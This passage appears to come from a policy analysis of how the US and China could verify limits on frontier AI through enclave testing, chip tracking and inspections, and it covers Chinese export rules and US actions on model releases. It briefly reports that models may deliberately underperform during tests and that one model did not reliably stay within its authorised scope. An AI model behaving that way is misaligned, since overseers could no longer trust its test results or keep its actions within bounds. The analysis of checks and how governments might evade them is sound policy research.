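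Outsiders never get the file of a closed model, so they need someone or something they trust to calculate the hash for them. One candidate is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an enclave can test a secret model with secret questions. A simplified version goes like this:

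1. The developer and the tester agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip. Both sides check the signature and make sure the software is the program they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases only the overall result and shuts down.

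The enclave can also sign a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out. After the release, the servers that run the model for customers would also have to use enclaves and sign the hash of the model they were running. If the two model hashes matched, customers would be getting the model that the tester had examined, and neither the tester nor the other government would have seen its weights.

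Trask and colleagues tried the method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI tests. In a 2024 trial, the British institute and Anthropic had tested only GPT-2, a long-obsolete model, on five rows of data. The new pilot is a clear advance, but it ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the full GLM-5.3 file would need the memory of at least 19 such chips.

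The participants were also friendlier to each other than Washington and Beijing would be. An enclave is secure only if the chip's manufacturer and the company that operates the computer don't work together to cheat. Google owned both the model and the computers in the pilot, and many of the authors work there. A Chinese developer testing its model on Nvidia chips would have to trust an American manufacturer, and an American developer using Huawei chips would have to trust a Chinese one. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied.

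Testing a model in a room that both governments guard would require less trust in the chips. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the tester supplies the computers and makes sure nobody tampers with them. The developer controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and checks what staff carry out. This is slower and more expensive, but Scher and Thiergart think it may be better when testers need to fine-tune the model, as they would before a release of open weights.

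Developers would worry about exposing their weights and the code that runs the model, since the code reveals how they built it. Testers would worry about exposing their questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers secrecy particularly important when a developer might train its model to fail those questions. Washington would also have to protect its classified benchmark.

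The result is sensitive too, because a rival could learn from a high score in hacking what the other country's spies might soon be able to do. The enclave could output only "pass" or "fail", which would reveal very little. But a company that narrowly failed couldn't find out why, and might suspect that the other government had rigged the test.

Even a perfect enclave can't ensure that a test measures a model's full abilities. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers, or the models themselves, may hold back during a test, and that it may be impossible to rule this out for very advanced systems. A matching hash would still prove that the company had released the model that was tested, but the test results would understate what that model could do.

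### Counting the chips

Checking a limit on training is harder because a violation leaves no public product, but outsiders can look for the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is conspicuously large for the building. In one trial, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 chips looks like any other air-conditioned building. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding the larger number would be difficult.

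How much that matters depends on the compute threshold. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in China's draft export rules, would take nine or ten months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the highest limit in the treaty proposed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would take three days. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of discovering a secret site during the longer run but almost none during the shorter one.

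Counting chips may be more reliable than searching for buildings, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, but perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

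Each country would need to know what the other's chips are computing, as well as where they are. Baker and colleagues propose that each country declare its large data centres and what it used them for. The other would then check that the declared work was real and within the rules, that it accounted for all the chips' time, and that there were no undeclared data centres. A violator would exploit the weakest check, so the system would be only as good as that check. The proposal covers work that uses thousands of chips for months, so it would miss most fine-tuning.

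The paper describes six ways to make these checks, which it calls layers. Each could in principle be enough on its own, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is, according to Baker and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features built into chips | The chips sign records of what they have computed | Common in simple forms, but probably hackable; may require new chips |
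| Network taps | Attached devices sample the data passing between chips | Possible to add to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Possible to add to existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Usable soon; effectiveness unclear |
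| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Usable soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies and surveillance | Already established; effectiveness unclear |

The chip features would give the clearest view because they record the computation itself, but they are also the hardest to trust. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this kind, and individual researchers on small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

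Attached devices avoid some of this trouble, because engineers can design them for security instead of speed and both governments can take samples apart. Inspectors would compare the chip use recorded by the sensors with the work the company declares, and would check the declaration by rerunning random pieces of that work on their own computers and comparing the results. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, and the declared work accounts for 280,000 of them. At the speed assumed above, the missing 20,000 chip-days could have performed about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 1 per cent of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors could ignore it, but it is more than two-thirds of a run of 10²⁴. A low threshold would therefore require far more accurate sensors and a better search for hidden sites.

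Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the chip features and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Little money was going into that research when they wrote. They found $4.1 million in grants for one leading type of attached device in 2024, about the price of 140 H100 chips.

The methods that depend on people need much less preparation. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Anyone who tampered with a chip or a meter would probably need accomplices, so whistleblowers could also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks.

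But these methods would probably work better against the United States than against China. American AI researchers often criticise their employers in public, while a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would risk an espionage charge. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, which would make it harder to identify who had talked. A government could still restrict a secret project to a small, carefully watched team.

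### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about what governments could do quickly, because they think giving inspectors access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. If both governments let them in, inspectors could count chips and install cameras within a year. In the same time, they could divide data centres into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still answer customers' questions, since that only requires sending out text. But it couldn't easily join thousands of other chips in a large training run, because the chips would have to exchange far more data. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any company's code.

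The same paper, dated November 2024, estimated that making a chip secure enough to report its own location would take at least two years, and that a reliable way of repeating parts of a training run would take one to five. Two years have now passed, and the technology is still patchy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such methods feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". That strengthens the case for relying on inspectors, but neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

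The treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would limit research as well as training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 measures governments could use to check the limits on research. This research can require far less hardware than a large training run. A study he cites found that researchers had developed around half of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of computers that small.

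Scher therefore relies mainly on people and software. Only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, so inspectors could concentrate on them. AI tools could read the code at known companies and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence the best ways to find secret projects, and suggests offering whistleblowers large rewards, and asylum for them and their families. He would also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. No country has ever used that right, which suggests that governments are reluctant to do so.

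All three papers agree that human sources would be useful from the start, but automation may make them less useful over time. Baker and colleagues note that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs, and so the number who might talk. In Scher's account, a secret project now needs both experts and chips. Once AI can do most of the research, such a project will need only chips, and undeclared data centres will be an even bigger problem than they are today.

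### How much confidence is enough

None of these methods offers certainty, but a government might reasonably settle for being 90 per cent sure, a figure Baker and colleagues use as an example. Several imperfect checks can be reliable together. If each of six checks had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, fewer than 2 per cent of violations would escape all six. In practice the failures would be related, because a government that could falsify the meter readings would probably be watching the employees as well.

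In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had to decide how much doubt about each other's compliance they could accept. Earlier arms treaties had relied largely on satellites, because Soviet leaders regarded inspections on their territory as spying. The new treaty let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases and watch crews destroy the missiles. It also covered a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, that made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. American inspectors stationed at its gates checked what came out for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

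Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate that the INF Treaty's inspections only had to catch militarily significant violations, early enough for the United States to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. The treaty met that standard for a long time. But the inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and American officials say that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. American intelligence detected the violation, and the United States raised it with Russia in 2013 and made it public in 2014. Russia denied the charge and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

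A ban on publishing weights meets Nitze's standard better than it first appears to, because the violator's main benefit would be new users, and the other government could respond by letting its own companies compete for them. But Nitze was thinking only of the benefit to the violating government, and criminals would keep the weights however the other government responded. Public safety would therefore gain more from checks before publication on how companies test their models and guard their weights than from quick detection afterwards.

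Nitze's standard is harder to meet for a limit on training, because a country can train a model much faster than it can build a missile force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a pause in frontier development in which either country may cheat. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the point where everyone else has stopped, and the other country has less time to notice and respond. Monitoring that was good enough in the first year might not be in the third, unless the two governments also limited how many chips they added.

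## How far Beijing will restrict Chinese developers

Checks on compliance matter only if each government is willing to restrict its own companies. Webster points out that Beijing could stop a company from publishing weights by law or by other means, and concludes that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The draft export rules of October 2026 would require a licence to send the strongest models' weights abroad, but the two ministries behind them promised to grant it almost automatically for open-source releases. The rules would give Beijing a power over open weights that it doesn't seem to plan to use much for now.

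### What open weights give China and what they cost

The most visible gain from publication is users abroad. GLM-5.3 is downloaded more than 400,000 times a month on Hugging Face, which suggests wide adoption, though one company's servers may download the same file many times. Webster thinks that people who build on Chinese models may come to view China more favorably, and that Qwen's users may buy more from Chinese cloud companies. Publication also helps start-ups attract investors and staff.

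Open weights also speed up the use of AI inside China, because a factory or hospital can adapt a downloaded model to its own work. This helps Beijing towards the target that the State Council, China's cabinet, set in August 2025 of more than 70 per cent adoption for new AI devices and agents by 2027.

Publishing open models also partly offsets American chip controls. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve customers while training their next models. Once they publish a model, other companies can run it on their own chips. Z.ai's models are available on Amazon Web Services, as The Straits Times reported, so Amazon's data centres handle some of the computing that Z.ai would otherwise need its own chips for. Webster adds that cheap open models put pressure on the prices of the leading American companies, which may please officials who resent the controls.

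The most obvious cost of publishing a model is lost revenue, because a company that hosts it owes the developer nothing unless the licence says so. Developers also give away some of their secrets. ChinaTalk notes that anyone can study the structure of an open-weight model.

Chinese people can also misuse published models. Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will close Chinese models to keep them from dissidents. He notes that internet users in China have to pass several identity checks, the authorities monitor the large platforms, and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for officials to act.

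### From private meetings to a draft rule

In April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore. In May, Chinese legal experts met to discuss rules for open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. They proposed a three-tier system in which companies would notify the authorities of basic tools, submit more advanced technology for a security review, and either keep the most sensitive frontier models unpublished or release them only within China. The proposal came from scholars, but it went further than anything the ministries have published since.

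The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, says the Commerce Ministry had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of Reuters' three unnamed sources said participants discussed limiting foreign access to both closed and open models. One said officials had also discussed punishing leaks of AI technology under the national security law and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. The ministry and the three companies did not respond to Reuters.

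In October the ministry said it had listened to the main companies before publishing its draft. That fits the report of the meetings but doesn't confirm what anyone proposed at them. Two of the sources also said the authorities feared that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos against China. This fear gives Beijing a reason to guard its best models and find flaws in its own software, but not obviously a reason to keep open weights from criminals.

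In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for openness, then for security and control, and closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster compares the pairing of openness with security to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. A 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI also puts "equal emphasis" on development and security. Webster concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two aims. This seems right, because the speech is compatible with either publishing or withholding a dangerous model.

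### What the October draft would restrict

The draft of 16 October, Announcement 48, proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count 6 prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries. Exporting the restricted technologies would require a licence.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, goes through them. The main prohibitions cover:

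- AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- high-performance AI agents for use in such systems;
- models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data security law;
- some tools for checking whether images, sound and video are genuine.

The restricted list includes the weights, source code and architecture of models above the draft's numerical thresholds or in the global top ten. It also includes AI that helps find software flaws and models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. Other entries cover AI agents, chip design, large clusters of AI chips, voice recognition, and translation between Chinese and minority languages.

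Press accounts don't always separate these entries. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times reads as if large models needed a licence only if they were trained on important data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list model size and important data as separate conditions, so a very large model would need a licence even if it wasn't trained on important data.

### What counts as an export

The ministry's answers to reporters, which IT之家 reproduces, explain how the rule would work. The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The consequences for a restricted model depend on what the company does with it:

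| What the company does | Controlled export? | What it would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No | No export licence |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights | Yes | A licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Yes | A licence, possibly automatic |
| Publishes new weights as open source | Yes | A licence, almost automatic |
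| Shares technology that is already public | No | No export licence |

Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a company exports its technology when it lets a foreign customer run the weights, even if it keeps all the intellectual property rights in them. Moving the weights to the company's own servers in Singapore would also be an export, because the file leaves China.

Under existing rules, a company that wants to export a restricted technology has to apply before it negotiates the details of a deal. Provincial officials have 30 working days to review the trade and technical aspects and decide. If they agree, the company can sign a contract and then apply for the export licence. This procedure doesn't suit a developer that posts model weights for anyone to download, since there is no buyer and no contract.

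The ministry therefore proposes "automatic licensing" for open-source releases, and says this would "basically" let companies export as soon as they report. Global Times, summarising the statement in English, says exports could "proceed upon registration". The word "basically" leaves room for exceptions, and the ministry hasn't published the detailed procedure. Akin notes that automatic licensing would be available only for restricted technologies, so it wouldn't help a developer that had trained a model on core data.

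Officials would review a Chinese developer's sale of its weights to one foreign bank, but the developer could expect a licence almost at once to publish the same weights for everyone, including criminals. Public safety would call for closer review of the publication than of the sale, because the bank could promise to guard the file. The final rules could narrow this difference in treatment by defining "open source" strictly. Z.ai and Moonshot attach commercial conditions to some of their weights, and the ministry hasn't said whether such releases would qualify as open source.

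### The registration rule and the missing final text

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October companies have had to register exports of any listed technology with the Commerce Ministry, including exports already under way. They must register before they sell the technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad, or let control of it pass to a foreign company. The ministry can add other cases. According to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the required information includes the recipient, country, intended use and expected value.

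ChinaTalk finds no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. ChinaTalk also sees the clause on foreign control as a response to the Manus deal, since the clause would stop a start-up from avoiding Chinese rules by moving its headquarters. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases.

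DeepSeek and MiniMax released models soon after they registered, which suggests that registration doesn't block publication. But the report of these releases comes from a social media account run by the state broadcaster, which had good reason to reassure companies. The broadcaster did not name the models or say whether any of them exceeded the draft thresholds.

Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. Akin's summary, posted on 20 November, calls the AI controls a proposal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, does too, though the firm may have written it before the consultation ended.

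A long wait between the draft and final rules would be normal. The ministry published a draft revision of the catalogue in late 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023. The law firm Han Kun reports in *因时而变* (2024) that the new catalogue had 134 entries, down from 164 in the 2020 edition. The ministry also narrowed or clarified some of the draft's new entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry. Chinese AI companies could win similar changes, such as a higher size threshold or a firmer promise of automatic licences.

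### Secrets, leverage or safety

The Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. But Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance", because Beijing had chosen industries in which China has a growing lead.

One explanation is that Beijing wants to protect valuable technology. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that managing the catalogue helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). The catalogue's history supports him. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, says the battery technologies added in July 2025 show China's confidence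 that it leads the world in them. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) reports that the same revision dropped controls on traditional Chinese architectural techniques, and their earlier inclusion shows that the catalogue was not just about public safety.

Others think Beijing is seeking bargaining power. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. The change gave Beijing a say in any sale. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) argues that officials are looking for new sources of leverage because other countries are working to end their dependence on Chinese rare earths. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply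 of open models, though it isn't doing so now. The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an international body that China proposed in 2025, which would make more sense as a way to win allies than to prevent misuse.

Withholding open weights would give China less leverage than withholding rare earths, though. A carmaker that runs out of magnets has to stop production, whereas foreign users of Chinese models would keep the copies they have. Even threatening to withhold later models might lead foreign companies to build on American or French models instead, and China would then lose some of the influence it has gained by releasing models openly.

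The third explanation, the ministry's own, is that some of the technologies would endanger both China and "the common security of humanity" if non-state actors obtained them. The ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code fits this concern, as does the biomedical list's ban on techniques for enhancing dangerous microbes. But the main entry for large models is based on how advanced a model is, and the ministry hasn't made automatic licensing conditional on a safety test.

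ChinaTalk attributes the entries on frontier models and chips mainly to protecting intellectual property, and those on training data, hacking and minority languages mainly to state security. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so Chinese officials may not see a conflict between the two aims.

The lenient treatment of open-source releases is the best evidence in the draft of Beijing's priorities. A government concerned above all with secrecy or misuse would not let companies publish their weights so easily. The simplest explanation is that Beijing still gives more weight to the benefits of openness but wants the legal power to restrict releases later. That is closest to Thorbecke's view, although officials may want this power for safety and secrecy as well as for bargaining.

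### What would reveal Beijing's priorities

A refused licence would be strong evidence, but the reason would matter. If officials blocked an open-weight release because the model scored high on a hacking test, but allowed an equally advanced model that scored low, the motive would probably be safety. A rule that models must score low enough on such a test to receive an automatic licence would be even stronger evidence, because it would apply to every company.

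If officials let a company publish its weights but stopped it from sharing its training methods, they would probably be protecting secrets. If Beijing were bargaining, it might approve exports to friendly countries and refuse the same model to others, or block licences after new American sanctions and release them once Washington made a concession. MOFCOM would probably call such a refusal a security decision, since in July it accused the United States of "politicizing and instrumentalising" technology and trade issues.

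The public may never see a refusal, because a company that expected one might not apply, or officials might privately discourage it from applying. This makes Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max hard to interpret. Alibaba may want to earn more from its best model, or it may have learned at the ministry's meetings that officials would prefer caution. If several Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their flagship models at about the same time, without a matching change in their finances, official pressure would become the more likely explanation.

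### Release inside China

An export rule governs foreign access, so a developer could offer a restricted model to Chinese customers, or give them the weights on private terms, without an export licence. China's domestic rules mostly cover services. The main one, the 2023 regulation that Webster quotes, applies to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The regulation exempts organisations that develop AI but don't offer it to the Chinese public, so publishing weights alone doesn't seem to trigger these duties. Most leading developers have to meet them anyway because they also run chatbots.

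These checks focus on a model's answers. A national standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. Testers ask the model questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into a company's network. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* does cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it is guidance and doesn't oblige a developer to withhold a model.

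Beijing could use the export licence to carry out its side of a reciprocal rule. It would only need to stop granting licences automatically to models that failed an agreed test, which the ministries could do in the final catalogue without a new law. But if thousands of Chinese companies could download a model's weights, foreigners would soon get them too. For the rule to work, Beijing would also have to stop developers from publishing the weights of failing models inside China, and neither its draft export controls nor its rules on chatbots clearly do that.

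## How far Washington will restrict American developers

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two new models, and OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own at the government's request. So the Trump administration will sometimes hold back an American model. But all three models were closed, each was held back for less than three weeks, and the administration has published no rule for deciding which model to stop next. It lets developers decide whether to publish their models' weights.

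American officials have done more to restrict Chinese companies than American ones. News reports often mix the two, although the measures have different targets.

| What Washington restricts | Examples from 2026 | Effect on American releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American developers | Testing before release, the June order to Anthropic, the White House Accord | Can delay closed models, but exempts open weights |
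| Chinese models in the United States | The order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | None |
| China's access to American technology | The November chip rule, action against distillation | Usually none, but the June order relied on export law |

### Voluntary testing

Trump nearly signed a stronger order on testing than the one now in force. A May draft would have asked developers to give the government access to their strongest models for 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order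 After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, Tom's Hardware reported. A developer that takes part would then release the model to "trusted partners" chosen with the government before offering it more widely, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. The order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing models, according to a clause they quote.

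CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. But Congress has not given it permanent legal standing (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

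On 4 August officials went through the detailed testing framework with developers at the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither condition clearly. Because open models are excluded, a company could submit a closed model for testing and publish the weights of an equally capable one without any federal test.

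Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had still not published the framework by 13 October. Chinese officials can hardly match American restraint without seeing the rules. Smaller American developers have a similar complaint. Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start by showing the framework only to some companies.

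### The June order to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied wherever the person lived, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

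The letter gave two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because a product might reach a hostile country's military intelligence services.

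Lawyers at Mayer Brown question whether these powers extend this far. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over the technology or source code, is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

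The government acted after learning of a possible way to jailbreak Fable. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials that the models were vulnerable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the technique had found only a few known, minor software flaws that other public models could find. It added that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic has a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government hasn't published its evidence. Still, if Anthropic's account is right, cooperating with government testers did not protect the company from a sudden ban.

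On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and about 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved American users. If so, the government was relying on something other than the June order, which Digital Policy Alert lists as revoked on 30 June.

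After the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The government cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The left-leaning think tank argues that complying with a government request isn't voluntary when the government has just punished a competitor. Lutnick's statement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted by Gokkoyun (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, supports this reading.

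For those few weeks, "de facto licensing" was a fair description. It may still be accurate, depending on what officials ask of companies under the unpublished framework. The think tank wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. It worries that a president could now hold back one company's model while letting a friendlier competitor release its own.

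### The September accord and state laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is much milder than the June order. It creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

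1. The company monitors its models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Because the first layer includes training, the accord covers accidents that a release rule would miss, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But each company can choose its own auditor, and the accord sets neither a common testing method nor a test result that would stop a release. Two companies could find the same dangerous skill in their models and make opposite decisions about release without breaking the accord.

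The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order on testing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The administration may still change course. Its Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

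Beijing doesn't seem to have replied formally to the June order or to the accord. The closest it came was the state broadcaster's August post, written between the two, which asked for proof that any rules would bind American companies too. The June order was evidence that the US government could bind them, but it had ended by then. The accord is voluntary, so it is unlikely to provide the proof the broadcaster asked for.

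Some states impose legal duties on developers. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risks, by the day of release. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers published weights. But the developer doesn't need the state's permission to release a model, and can do so even after reporting a serious risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Legislators first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban.

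Even these duties may not last. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws.

### Models that companies held back

American developers have also withheld models without being ordered to. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April because, as Gold reported, it wasn't comfortable releasing a model with such strong hacking skills. In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

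The two companies were worried about different dangers. Mythos could help an attacker, so giving it to defenders first made sense. GPT-6.1 Astra might exceed its instructions even when its user meant no harm, so restricting it to trusted users would not solve that problem.

Both decisions cost the companies possible revenue, which suggests some restraint is compatible with competition. But Beijing couldn't treat them as American commitments, because the companies can reverse them at any time.

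### Publishing American weights

No federal rule in force appears to limit the publication of an American model's weights. The Trump administration dropped the Biden-era export rule, which in any case covered only closed models' weights. Axios reports that the terms of the voluntary testing framework cannot be used to restrict open models after release.

Federal policy encourages American open models. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" but says the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It presents them as a way to spread American technology and values, and proposes giving start-ups and academics easier access to computing power. The rise of Chinese open-weight models has strengthened the argument for supporting American ones. When officials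 discussed how to respond to Kimi K3, some wanted to encourage American alternatives as well as warn businesses against using Chinese models.

A joint rule on dangerous weights would reverse current American policy, even if it had little effect on OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration could reconcile the rule with that policy by setting a high threshold and promoting models below it, but nothing it has published suggests it is looking for one.

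### Chinese models in the United States

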